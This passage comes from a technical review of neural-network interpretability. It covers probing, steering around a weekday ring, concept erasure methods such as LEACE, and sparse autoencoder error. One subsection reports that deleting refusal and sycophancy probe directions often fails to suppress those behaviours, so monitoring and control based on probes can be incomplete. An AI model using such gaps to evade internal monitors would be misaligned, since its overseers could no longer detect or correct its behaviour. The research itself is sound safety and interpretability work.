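The article vectors match Pythia's R² for coordinates and nearly match Llama's for year of death. They have an advantage, because each vector is already linked to the right entity and the datasets come from the text the vectors were trained on. But Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors, even though R² is almost the same. This is possible because a few very large misses dominate the squared error.

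In the subtraction experiment described earlier, removing the part of the activations that static embeddings predict took out at most a third of the variance, but it lowered Llama's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Neither null reproduced these drops. However, static embeddings also contain country and century, so the loss of this group information could explain the drops entirely.

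Barenholtz therefore subtracted the group code first and the remaining static information second. The within-country correlations in Llama fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The within-century correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03. So most of the order within countries remains after removing the linear part of both country labels and word associations, which is evidence that the representation contains more than a list of countries. The remaining order could still come from richer word associations than static embeddings capture. Barenholtz argues only that decoding accuracy can't settle whether language models have internal maps, not that they lack them.

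### Steering around the weekday ring

The days of the week are discrete, but a circle through them also has points between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues observed that activations for the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They still thought the circle might represent continuous time, because the activations shift slightly for phrases such as "very early on Monday".

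Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) offered stronger evidence for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In manifold steering, a researcher replaces an activation with successive points along such a curve. The usual alternative, linear steering, moves it in a straight line from one average to another.

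Steering along the activation curve moved the model's probability smoothly through the days in order, while linear steering made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The total deviation was 0.34 for steering along the activation curve and 0.93 for linear steering. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.99.

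The correlation compares distances between the seven averages, so it doesn't test the arcs. The steering does test them, but it is applied at layer 28 of 32, at the position where the model is about to answer. The last few layers convert activations into output scores fairly directly, so an activation halfway between two answers can split the probability between them even if no ordinary input produces that activation.

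### Activation plateaus

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, steered the same model around a weekday ring at layer 2, which leaves many more layers to process the edit. They changed the activation at the name of the day in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Equal steps around the ring now had very unequal effects, with the output changing little near each weekday and quickly in between. The same thing happened when they edited the activation at the name of the day in the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

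The flat parts of the staircase are examples of activation plateaus. To find a plateau, a researcher takes two texts that differ only in their last token, moves gradually from one activation to the other in an early layer, and records the effect later in the model. Often the output stays close to that of the first text for most of the way, then switches abruptly to that of the second. According to *Activation plateaus*, the flat regions in GPT-2 Large get flatter with more layers between the edit and the measurement, and they disappear when researchers hold the outputs of the feed-forward blocks fixed. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that untrained models lack such regions and that the boundaries sharpen during training.

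To map the plateaus around the ring, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each layer-28 coordinate changes per small change in each layer-2 coordinate. Its overall size measures how sensitive layer 28 is to changes at layer 2 in all directions. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

The size of the effect depends on the direction. For small movements along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. Over all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the ring and 1.01 overall. Excluding weekday names from the output weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

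Low sensitivity may also have a cause that has little to do with weekdays. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations in various directions in six language models and found plateaus in general text. A push along an even mixture of two concept directions, such as wealth and gender, had to be larger than a push along either one alone to change the output much. They interpret this as error correction, in which later layers suppress the small stray signals that superposition creates. If they are right, a plateau shows that the model tolerates small deviations from a familiar activation. The seven minima are consistent with seven discrete states but don't establish them without evidence about what the arcs contain.

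### What lies between the days

If the ring represented continuous time, the hours of Monday should spread along it towards Sunday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

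They also tested whether the model uses position on the ring to represent the time of day. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). An edit of the same size along the late–early direction outside the ring moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the ring, and this representation affects its answers.

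Points between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. For every pair of days, the researchers varied sentences from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through an even split to the reverse. As the sentence became less certain, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke. At an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre, with almost no change in angle. Averages would have been misleading, because the average of a Monday cluster and a Thursday cluster lies between the two days even if no activation does. The clusters for neighbouring days are too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the arcs between those days, which are the most important ones.

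In ordinary text, differences in context obscured the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 web excerpts that ended in the name of a weekday. The activations for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared, because the context had mostly shifted all seven days together. The subtraction could not have hidden movement around the ring, because rotating seven evenly spaced points about their centre leaves their average unchanged.

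These results are stronger evidence than the sensitivity map against reading the weekday ring as continuous, but they cover only one concept, which is itself discrete. Gupta and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. They also note that the high sensitivity between days might depend on the curve they chose. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

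### Checking a probe for groups and gaps

Both cases suggest checks for any probe. The first is to compute η² for every obvious grouping of the inputs. If the probe's R² is no higher than η², group membership alone could account for the score.

The next step is to test whether activations occur between the groups, using inputs that would be expected to fall there, such as towns near a border if the groups are regions, or times near midnight if they are days. The researcher should plot individual activations, not group averages, and fit the plot's axes on separate data. If one word can be varied while the context stays fixed, subtracting the average activation over the alternative words removes context-dependent shifts that would otherwise blur the gaps.

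To test for order within groups, the researcher can subtract a one-hot group code from the activations, fit a new probe and correlate its predictions with the true values inside each group. The new probe's R² is uninformative because its maximum possible value is low. The researcher should also compare the ordinary probe's within-group correlation with the value expected from a smooth code of the same accuracy, because a correlation of 0.12 can be either a failure or exactly what blur would produce.

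Holding out whole groups tests whether the probe has learned a continuous scale or only a separate value for each group. Predicting a missing group in the middle of the range requires interpolation, while predicting one at the end requires extrapolation, which a linear probe will fail if the representation is curved, even if it is continuous. The two kinds of group should therefore have separate scores. Sarfati and colleagues succeeded at interpolation, the easier test, with lists of numbers, estimating the probe for an intermediate mean from the probes for neighbouring means.

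Finally, a researcher can move an activation between two groups and see whether the network treats it as an intermediate value. The edit should come many layers before the output and be compared with edits of the same size in other directions. Sarfati and colleagues steered in the last layer, so their result has the same weakness as steering between weekdays at layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues give a better example, using a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and they collected activations across its whole range. When they moved an activation along the fitted curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along a straight line between the same endpoints, the car blurred and then jumped.

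## What can still be read after the probe's direction is deleted

To test whether a network needs a property, researchers can delete the probe's direction while the network runs. They usually take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions depend on the deletion having removed the property, but a new probe fitted to the edited activations often predicts the property as well as the original probe did. One reason is that the best direction for reading a property usually differs from the direction in which activations move when the property changes.

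### The direction of reading and the direction of variation

Let y be the property and n an unrelated signal, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the activation be

x = (y + n, n).

The first coordinate alone predicts y with an R² of 0.5, because it also contains n. Subtracting the second coordinate removes n, so the best probe has weights w = (1, −1) and predicts y exactly. The two weights are equal in size even though the second coordinate is unrelated to y. When y increases by 1, the activation moves by a = (1, 0), which is 45° away from the probe's direction.

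In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagined one brain-recording channel that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. They warned that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

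The direction of variation can be calculated from the probe's weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

a = Σw / Var(w·x).

The covariance between the activation and the target is parallel to the slope in the reverse regression, of the activation on the target. For a yes-or-no target, it is parallel to the difference between the two classes' average activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers not to rely on a photograph's background, and the difference of means worked better for this than the directions of the probes they tried.

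The difference of means can also give a more stable estimate of a direction than penalised regression. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used both methods to fit directions for a behaviour of language models on two separate halves of 100 test items. The cosine similarity between the directions from the two halves was 0.82 for the difference of means and only 0.29 for the regression. Both methods separated held-out items about equally well, so probes with similar scores can point in very different directions.

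Deleting the probe's direction from x leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2). A new probe on this has an R² of (1/2)² / (1 + 1/4), or 0.2. In the earlier example with b + z, a new probe succeeded because a second coordinate also contained the target. Here only one coordinate of x contains y, but the deletion removes only part of y. If n had a standard deviation of 0.1, the original probe would still be perfect and the new one would reach an R² of 0.96.

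### Three ways to delete a property

Single-direction ablation is the simplest method. The researcher projects the probe's direction out of each activation at the chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers on the result.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats this step by training a new probe on what remains after each deletion and deleting its direction too, until no linear probe beats chance. In the example, the second probe reads along (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0), so n is lost along with y.

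LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, does not need to be repeated. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if those activations are all equal, the probe gives every class the same average output. Under the usual convex losses, variation around that output cannot lower the average loss.

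For a single target with average ȳ, the LEACE formula reduces to

LEACE(x) = x − a(ŷ − ȳ),

where ŷ is the best linear prediction of y and a is calculated from the weights of that prediction. The edit estimates the property along the reading direction and subtracts it along the direction of variation. When the probe is perfect, as here, the result is the activation residual plus a constant.

| Edit | What remains of (y + n, n) | R² of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
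|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's direction | (n + y/2, n + y/2) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Iterative projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Delete the direction of variation | (0, n) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0 | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit of this form (a linear map plus a constant) achieves linear erasure with a smaller average squared change. When they tried to remove part of speech from BERT's activations, 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and still left a classifier above the majority-class baseline, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE doesn't guarantee erasure against nonlinear probes, and it doesn't stop later layers from making the property linearly readable again.

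### Refitting the probe

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked what single-direction ablation leaves behind. The main experiments used four-layer networks with activations of 128 numbers, built on five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer kind of recurrent network), and the older LSTM and GRU. Each network learned one of three tasks, answering at every position in a sequence. In parity, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, the network combines rearrangements of three objects, with six possible results. In the bracket task, the answer is the current nesting depth.

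There were 60 networks, with four training runs for each combination. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer. In 58 networks, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The other two were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them differed substantially. For the transformer on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after.

A probe for K classes has K − 1 independent directions, and new probes could still read the concept after Jiang deleted all of them. A concept may be readable in far more than K − 1 dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied three language models doing arithmetic and found probe subspaces with a median of 9 dimensions and a maximum of 199. On addition, the largest variance outside these subspaces averaged 6 to 8 times the noise level.

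On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The drop therefore shows that later computation is sensitive to a change in that direction, but not what happens when the depth is missing. The same check, training a new probe after the deletion, applies when researchers delete SAE features that point along a probe's direction.

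Jiang explains the recovery with an activation that contains two copies of the target, (y, y), and a probe that reads the first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). If later layers use the first copy, the network fails even though y is still present. If they use the second, the deletion has no effect even though the network needs y. A new probe can recover y in both cases, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the surviving copy. Testing that would require editing the surviving copy.

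Recovery doesn't prove that there are two separate copies either, since (y + n, n) has only one. Parity is a yes-or-no target, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem, deleting the single direction between the two class averages would leave nothing for a linear probe to learn. Yet Jiang's iterative procedure deleted an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the architecture, and sometimes stopped at its limit of 100 before reaching chance. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on which directions the probes happen to learn, and isn't a count of copies. A successful refit does establish that the information extends beyond the deleted direction, either as a further copy or as part of a signal spread over several coordinates.

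### Deleting everything a linear probe can read

To better test whether a network needs a property, Jiang ran the network with all the directions found by iterative projection deleted. Deleting dozens of directions can do damage whatever they represent, so Jiang compared this with deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. The losses in the table are shares of the network's original advantage over chance.

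| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss from deletion | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 71% | 2% |
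| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 89% | 1% |

The last two rows are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. In the small networks, ablating a single direction on parity and permutations caused a loss of at most 4.9%, which would normally count as evidence that the representation was unused. Iterative deletion reversed that conclusion, causing losses between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations. The contrast may be smaller for parity, because an appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

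The large losses are expected. On parity and permutations, the probe's target is also the network's answer, and Jiang mostly made the deletion after the last layer, where little remains except the output step. A network that can no longer read its answer there should fail. The tasks are a good control because the network almost certainly uses the representation, yet deleting a single direction still often had little effect.

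In a Mamba run on parity, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 directions were deleted, but this network, unlike the others, still solved the task as well as before. The final normalisation step is nonlinear, so it may have made the answer linearly readable again.

The bracket results are harder to interpret at the full number of deletions, because removing 100 of 128 random directions is itself destructive. With 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 83% from the targeted deletion and 4% from the random one. The random subspaces match the number of directions but not the variance removed, so part of the difference could come from deleting high-variance directions. The erasures were also often incomplete. At least one run reached the limit in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and small network, and only 4 of 16 runs of the pretrained models reached chance.

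Jiang also compared the layer where a probe read bracket depth best with the layer where deleting one direction did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the probe did best at layer 11, but deletion did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, the probe did best at layer 23, where deletion lowered performance by less than 1 point. The largest drop was 46 points, at layer 19. In Pythia-410M, the probe did best at layer 22 and deletion did the most damage at layer 9. The losses varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points. A single-direction sweep also measures only how sensitive a layer is to the deletion, so it can't locate where the network depends on the property.

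The layer where erasure does the most damage can also depend on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with iterative projection. Probes had read part of speech best from layers earlier than 11.

LEACE removes so little that it can be applied to every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Scrubbing part of speech raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions of the same size had no effect. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achievable from token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the edits probably disrupted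 other things too.

### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers also use probe directions to monitor and control behaviour. In June 2026 an independent researcher proposed testing whether deleting such a direction can "silence" a behaviour, as well as whether the direction can detect and steer it. The tests covered refusal and sycophancy in models from four families, using directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression.

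Steering worked in every case, but deletion often didn't. In Gemma-2, deleting the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. In Llama-3, deleting the difference-of-means direction suppressed sycophancy, while deleting the logistic-regression direction had no effect. Neither method of finding a direction was reliably better.

The proposed explanation is that a difference of means includes anything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the requests a model refuses also tend to be shorter, the direction will mix refusal with length. To detect this, the check removes the direction in which activations vary most within each class, rescales the rest, and computes the difference of means again. The researcher keeps the old direction if its cosine similarity with the new one is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the new one. The check then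 deletes the chosen direction at every token. It accepts the direction only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero, and otherwise raises an alarm. In Gemma-2, deleting the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and other settings, the check accepted all 17 directions that worked and flagged the other 5. But the threshold of 0.80 came from the same 22 cases. None of their similarities fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have sorted them identically, and there is no evidence yet that 0.80 works for other behaviours.

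Passing the check is useful evidence that deleting the direction changes the behaviour. The alarm is meant to signal that no linear direction at the layer can suppress the behaviour. That claim is too strong because the check deletes only one direction. The check also doesn't refit a probe or compare the result with random directions. After a failed check, the model may still be using information that the deletion left behind, or later layers may have rebuilt what it removed.

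### Information that no linear probe can read

Even perfect linear erasure can leave a property fully intact. Let y and s each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently, and let the activation be (s, sy). Both classes have an average activation of (0, 0), so every linear probe is at chance. But multiplying the two coordinates gives y exactly. A network's next layer can do the same with ordinary units, because

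|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2y,

and two rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, add up to an absolute value.

Fel and colleagues observed such a code in DINOv2, an image model they were training to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They applied LEACE to the ninth block during training to remove background information. A new linear probe at that block had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again. The activations for the two backgrounds had the same mean but different covariances. The network could adapt to the eraser during training, so an eraser applied to a finished model might leave a weaker code.

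Nonlinear erasure has been difficult. In an early approach, Ravfogel and colleagues applied linear erasure to nonlinear functions of the activation, defined by a kernel. This blocked the kind of nonlinear probe it was designed for, but the protection didn't transfer to other kinds. A low score from one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence of erasure. A high score on a residual can also mislead, because it can come from the variable a researcher meant to subtract.

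*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same for every class. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the property, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that code and the property's true value. Because the decoder is given the property, the code doesn't have to contain it. Both studies removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then tested how well classifiers could predict gender and profession.

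| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Saillenfest and Lemberger's projections discard at least four fifths of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations. Simai and colleagues compared their own method with Obliviator, another recent nonlinear eraser. When gender accuracy was about the same for both, Obliviator's accuracy on profession was 56% to 61%. On representations from a small Llama model, Simai and colleagues' method kept 81% accuracy on profession, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy, compared with 53.5% by chance.

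By comparison, when Belrose and colleagues removed only the linear information about gender from the same kind of data, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Some of the extra loss in accuracy from nonlinear erasure is unavoidable because men and women are unevenly distributed across professions, so information about someone's profession also reveals something about their gender. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can erase a property completely and preserve everything else, but only if the property is independent of the rest of the content and training reaches a perfect solution.

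This loss of related information also limits nonlinear erasure as a test of what a network uses. If a language model performed worse after an edit that removed gender completely, the reason could be that the edit also removed related information about professions.

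## Dark matter: what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to reconstruct the whole activation, whereas a linear probe predicts one chosen property. Like a probe's residual, the SAE's error contains whatever a linear description misses. If each activation were only a sum of a few directions, a large enough SAE should reconstruct it with almost no error.

In practice, SAEs leave quite a lot of the variance in activations unexplained. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the total variance of the SAE error divided by that of the activations. Shi and colleagues list SAEs with up to 33.5 million directions for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. These explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, so the FVU could be as high as 35%.

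### An error that levels off above zero

An arbitrarily large SAE could reconstruct its inputs perfectly. The researchers behind *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore expected the error to fall towards zero as they made SAEs larger. They fitted the error L as a function of the dictionary size n and the number k of directions active at once, using a layer five sixths of the way through a model from the GPT-4 series:

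L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The term with n shrinks as the dictionary grows, while B(k) is a floor that remains at any size. The fit was substantially worse without B(k).

The researchers don't fully understand why the floor exists. They suspect that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured to completely unstructured, and that the error from the less structured ones falls more slowly as the dictionary size n grows. On pure Gaussian noise with 768 coordinates, the error fell as n^(−0.04). On activations of similar size from GPT-2 small, it fell as roughly n^(−0.26). Halving the error takes a dictionary 14 times as large at the GPT-2 rate and about 33 million times as large at the noise rate. Even a hundredfold increase would lower the noise error by only 17%, a decline that is hard to distinguish from a constant when fitting a curve. The floor could therefore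 be a true limit or a part of the error that declines very slowly.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 directions active at a time. Shi and colleagues give the result as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 directions leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs the researchers had.

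### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the errors of 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. These SAEs cover layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped about the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their linear maps on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000, so overfitting can't explain a high R².

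Write e for the SAE error, x − SAE(x). The researchers fitted three regressions:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + c,

e ≈ Bx + b,

‖e_large‖² ≈ s ‖e_small‖².

The linear probe *a* predicts only the size of the error. Its R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 for most SAEs, though lower in the first and last few layers. Predictions from the activation's length, the number of active directions or the model's own loss were much worse. So were predictions from the token's identity, except in the first few layers, where they beat the probe.

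The matrix B predicts the whole error vector. Its R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active directions. Shi and colleagues caution that this R² is an average over coordinates. A coordinate with little error counts as much as one with a lot, so the figure is not exactly the share of the error's variance that B explains.

The remaining regression uses a single number s to predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token from a smaller SAE's. This worked well for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and best when the two SAEs were similar in size. Larger and smaller SAEs therefore have their largest errors on the same tokens.

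The high R² for predicting the size of the errors suggests that they contain many sparse features that the SAEs haven't learned. Suppose that an error is a sum of features with perpendicular unit directions y₁, y₂, …, and that feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, and a probe with weights s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … outputs exactly this sum. By contrast, no linear function of Gaussian noise centred on zero can predict the noise's length, because a noise vector and its negative are equally likely and have the same length.

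### Ruling out simple shrinkage

If an SAE only scaled its input x down to 0.9x, its error vector would be 0.1x, which the linear map B would predict perfectly even though no feature was missing. Early SAEs did underestimate feature strengths, and the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations.

Engels and colleagues tested whether shrinkage explains the predicted error, Bx, by comparing its direction with that of x. Pure shrinkage would give a cosine similarity close to 1, but they found about 0.5. Only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length therefore lies along x, so shrinkage can't explain most of the predicted error.

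Even that quarter may not be shrinkage. Suppose an SAE omits features that are perpendicular to the ones it keeps and that make up 19% of the squared length of the activation x. Its reconstruction is then √0.81, or 0.9, times as long as x, and its error has a cosine similarity of √0.19, or 0.44, with x. Both numbers are close to the measured ones, even though this SAE hasn't scaled anything down. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured shrinkage more directly in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by calculating the single factor that would best rescale an SAE's reconstructions. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, this factor was close to 1, which means there was almost no shrinkage.

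### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error. The names describe whether a linear map can predict each part from the activation, which has little to do with the shape of a representation. In the three-coordinate example, the SAE missed the height of the parabola, 3z² − 1. The height is a curved function of the target, but it is also the activation's second coordinate, so the entire error is linear.

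Conversely, an SAE can miss an ordinary linear feature and leave part of it in the nonlinear error, so a large nonlinear error does not prove that a network has nonlinear features. In the earlier example, two rare features are stored in one number, f₁ − f₂. An SAE that had learned only the direction for f₁ would leave f₂ in its error. Because f₁ interferes, a linear map could predict only about half the variance of that error, and the other half would count as nonlinear.

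In the middle layers studied most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear error was roughly the same share of the activation's variance at every dictionary size for a fixed number of active directions. This share fell when more directions were active. In other layers, it also seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

For the layer-20 SAE with 16,384 directions and about 60 active, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. Assuming the nonlinear error stays constant, combining this result with the fitted curve gives a rough breakdown of the error for larger SAEs.

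| Dictionary size | Total error (share of activation variance) | Nonlinear error | Linear error | Linear share of the total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 16% | 10% | 38% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 16% | 6% | 29% |
| Extrapolated limit | 19% | 16% | 3% | 16% |

The errors of larger SAEs are less predictable because their linear error has shrunk, and the nonlinear error makes up more of what is left.

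Engels and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the SAE error into features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that is not a sparse sum of directions, and errors the SAE itself introduces, for instance by giving a learned feature the wrong strength. If the unlearned features lie almost perpendicular to the learned ones, B can recover them, so they count as linear error. A larger dictionary includes more of them, so the linear error shrinks. The introduced error comes from the active directions, whose number is fixed, so this error could plausibly stay about the same.

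The researchers tested this explanation on artificial activations whose correct breakdown they knew. They used the reconstructions of a real SAE as the activations and hid some of its directions to imitate unlearned features. They added Gaussian noise to these activations to imitate the dense component, and to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. But when they built activations from random directions instead, the method gave the wrong pattern even without noise. The breakdown for real activations therefore depends on the missing features resembling those that SAEs have learned.

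### How different the two parts are

If introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear part, that part should contain fewer unlearned features than the linear part. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this. Across the SAEs they studied, the activation predicted the size of the nonlinear error less well than the size of the linear error. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from the layer-20 SAE with 16,384 directions. The new SAEs left unexplained 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error.

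The researchers then had a language model describe the directions in the new SAEs and use only those descriptions to predict when each direction would be active. It scored about five percentage points higher on directions from the linear error than on those from the nonlinear error. These differences are small. A sparse dictionary still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that part can't be pure noise.

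Both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output. When activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part.

Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had little success. An SAE's encoder sets the active directions and their strengths in a single step, and the resulting combination may be poor. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good combination separately for each activation. With the same number of active directions, this reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

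They also tried to predict the layer-20 error from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream one layer earlier. Each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but partly because the nonlinear error is defined as x − SAE(x) − Bx, which includes that reconstruction.

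### Features that SAEs have not learned

Unlearned features are the best-supported explanation for the linear error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs even though its largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers copied directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding every direction that had no close match in the smaller dictionary reduced the squared error by about 10%.

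If an SAE misses rare features because its capacity is limited, training it on less varied text should help it reconstruct that text. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. At the same sparsity, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on a broad range of text. They also had directions for specific ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, while many of the Gemma Scope directions active on the same text represented common words such as "often" or "get".

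The medical SAEs had less total error than Gemma Scope's, and their error was less linearly predictable, as we would expect if they had learned more of the missing features. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remainder as smaller and more purely nonlinear, and they conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. But their formula measures nonlinear error as a share of the activation's total variance, so the medical SAEs' higher figure means they had more nonlinear error than Gemma Scope's in absolute terms. Training on one domain seems to reduce only the linear error.

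The medical data were also unusually uniform. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning their format. An SAE trained this way would probably do worse on other text, and a researcher would need to know in advance which domain mattered.

### Dense components

Some properties, such as a token's position in the text, are present in almost every activation. An SAE can represent such a property only by keeping a direction active nearly all the time, which uses up part of the limited number of directions it can activate at once.

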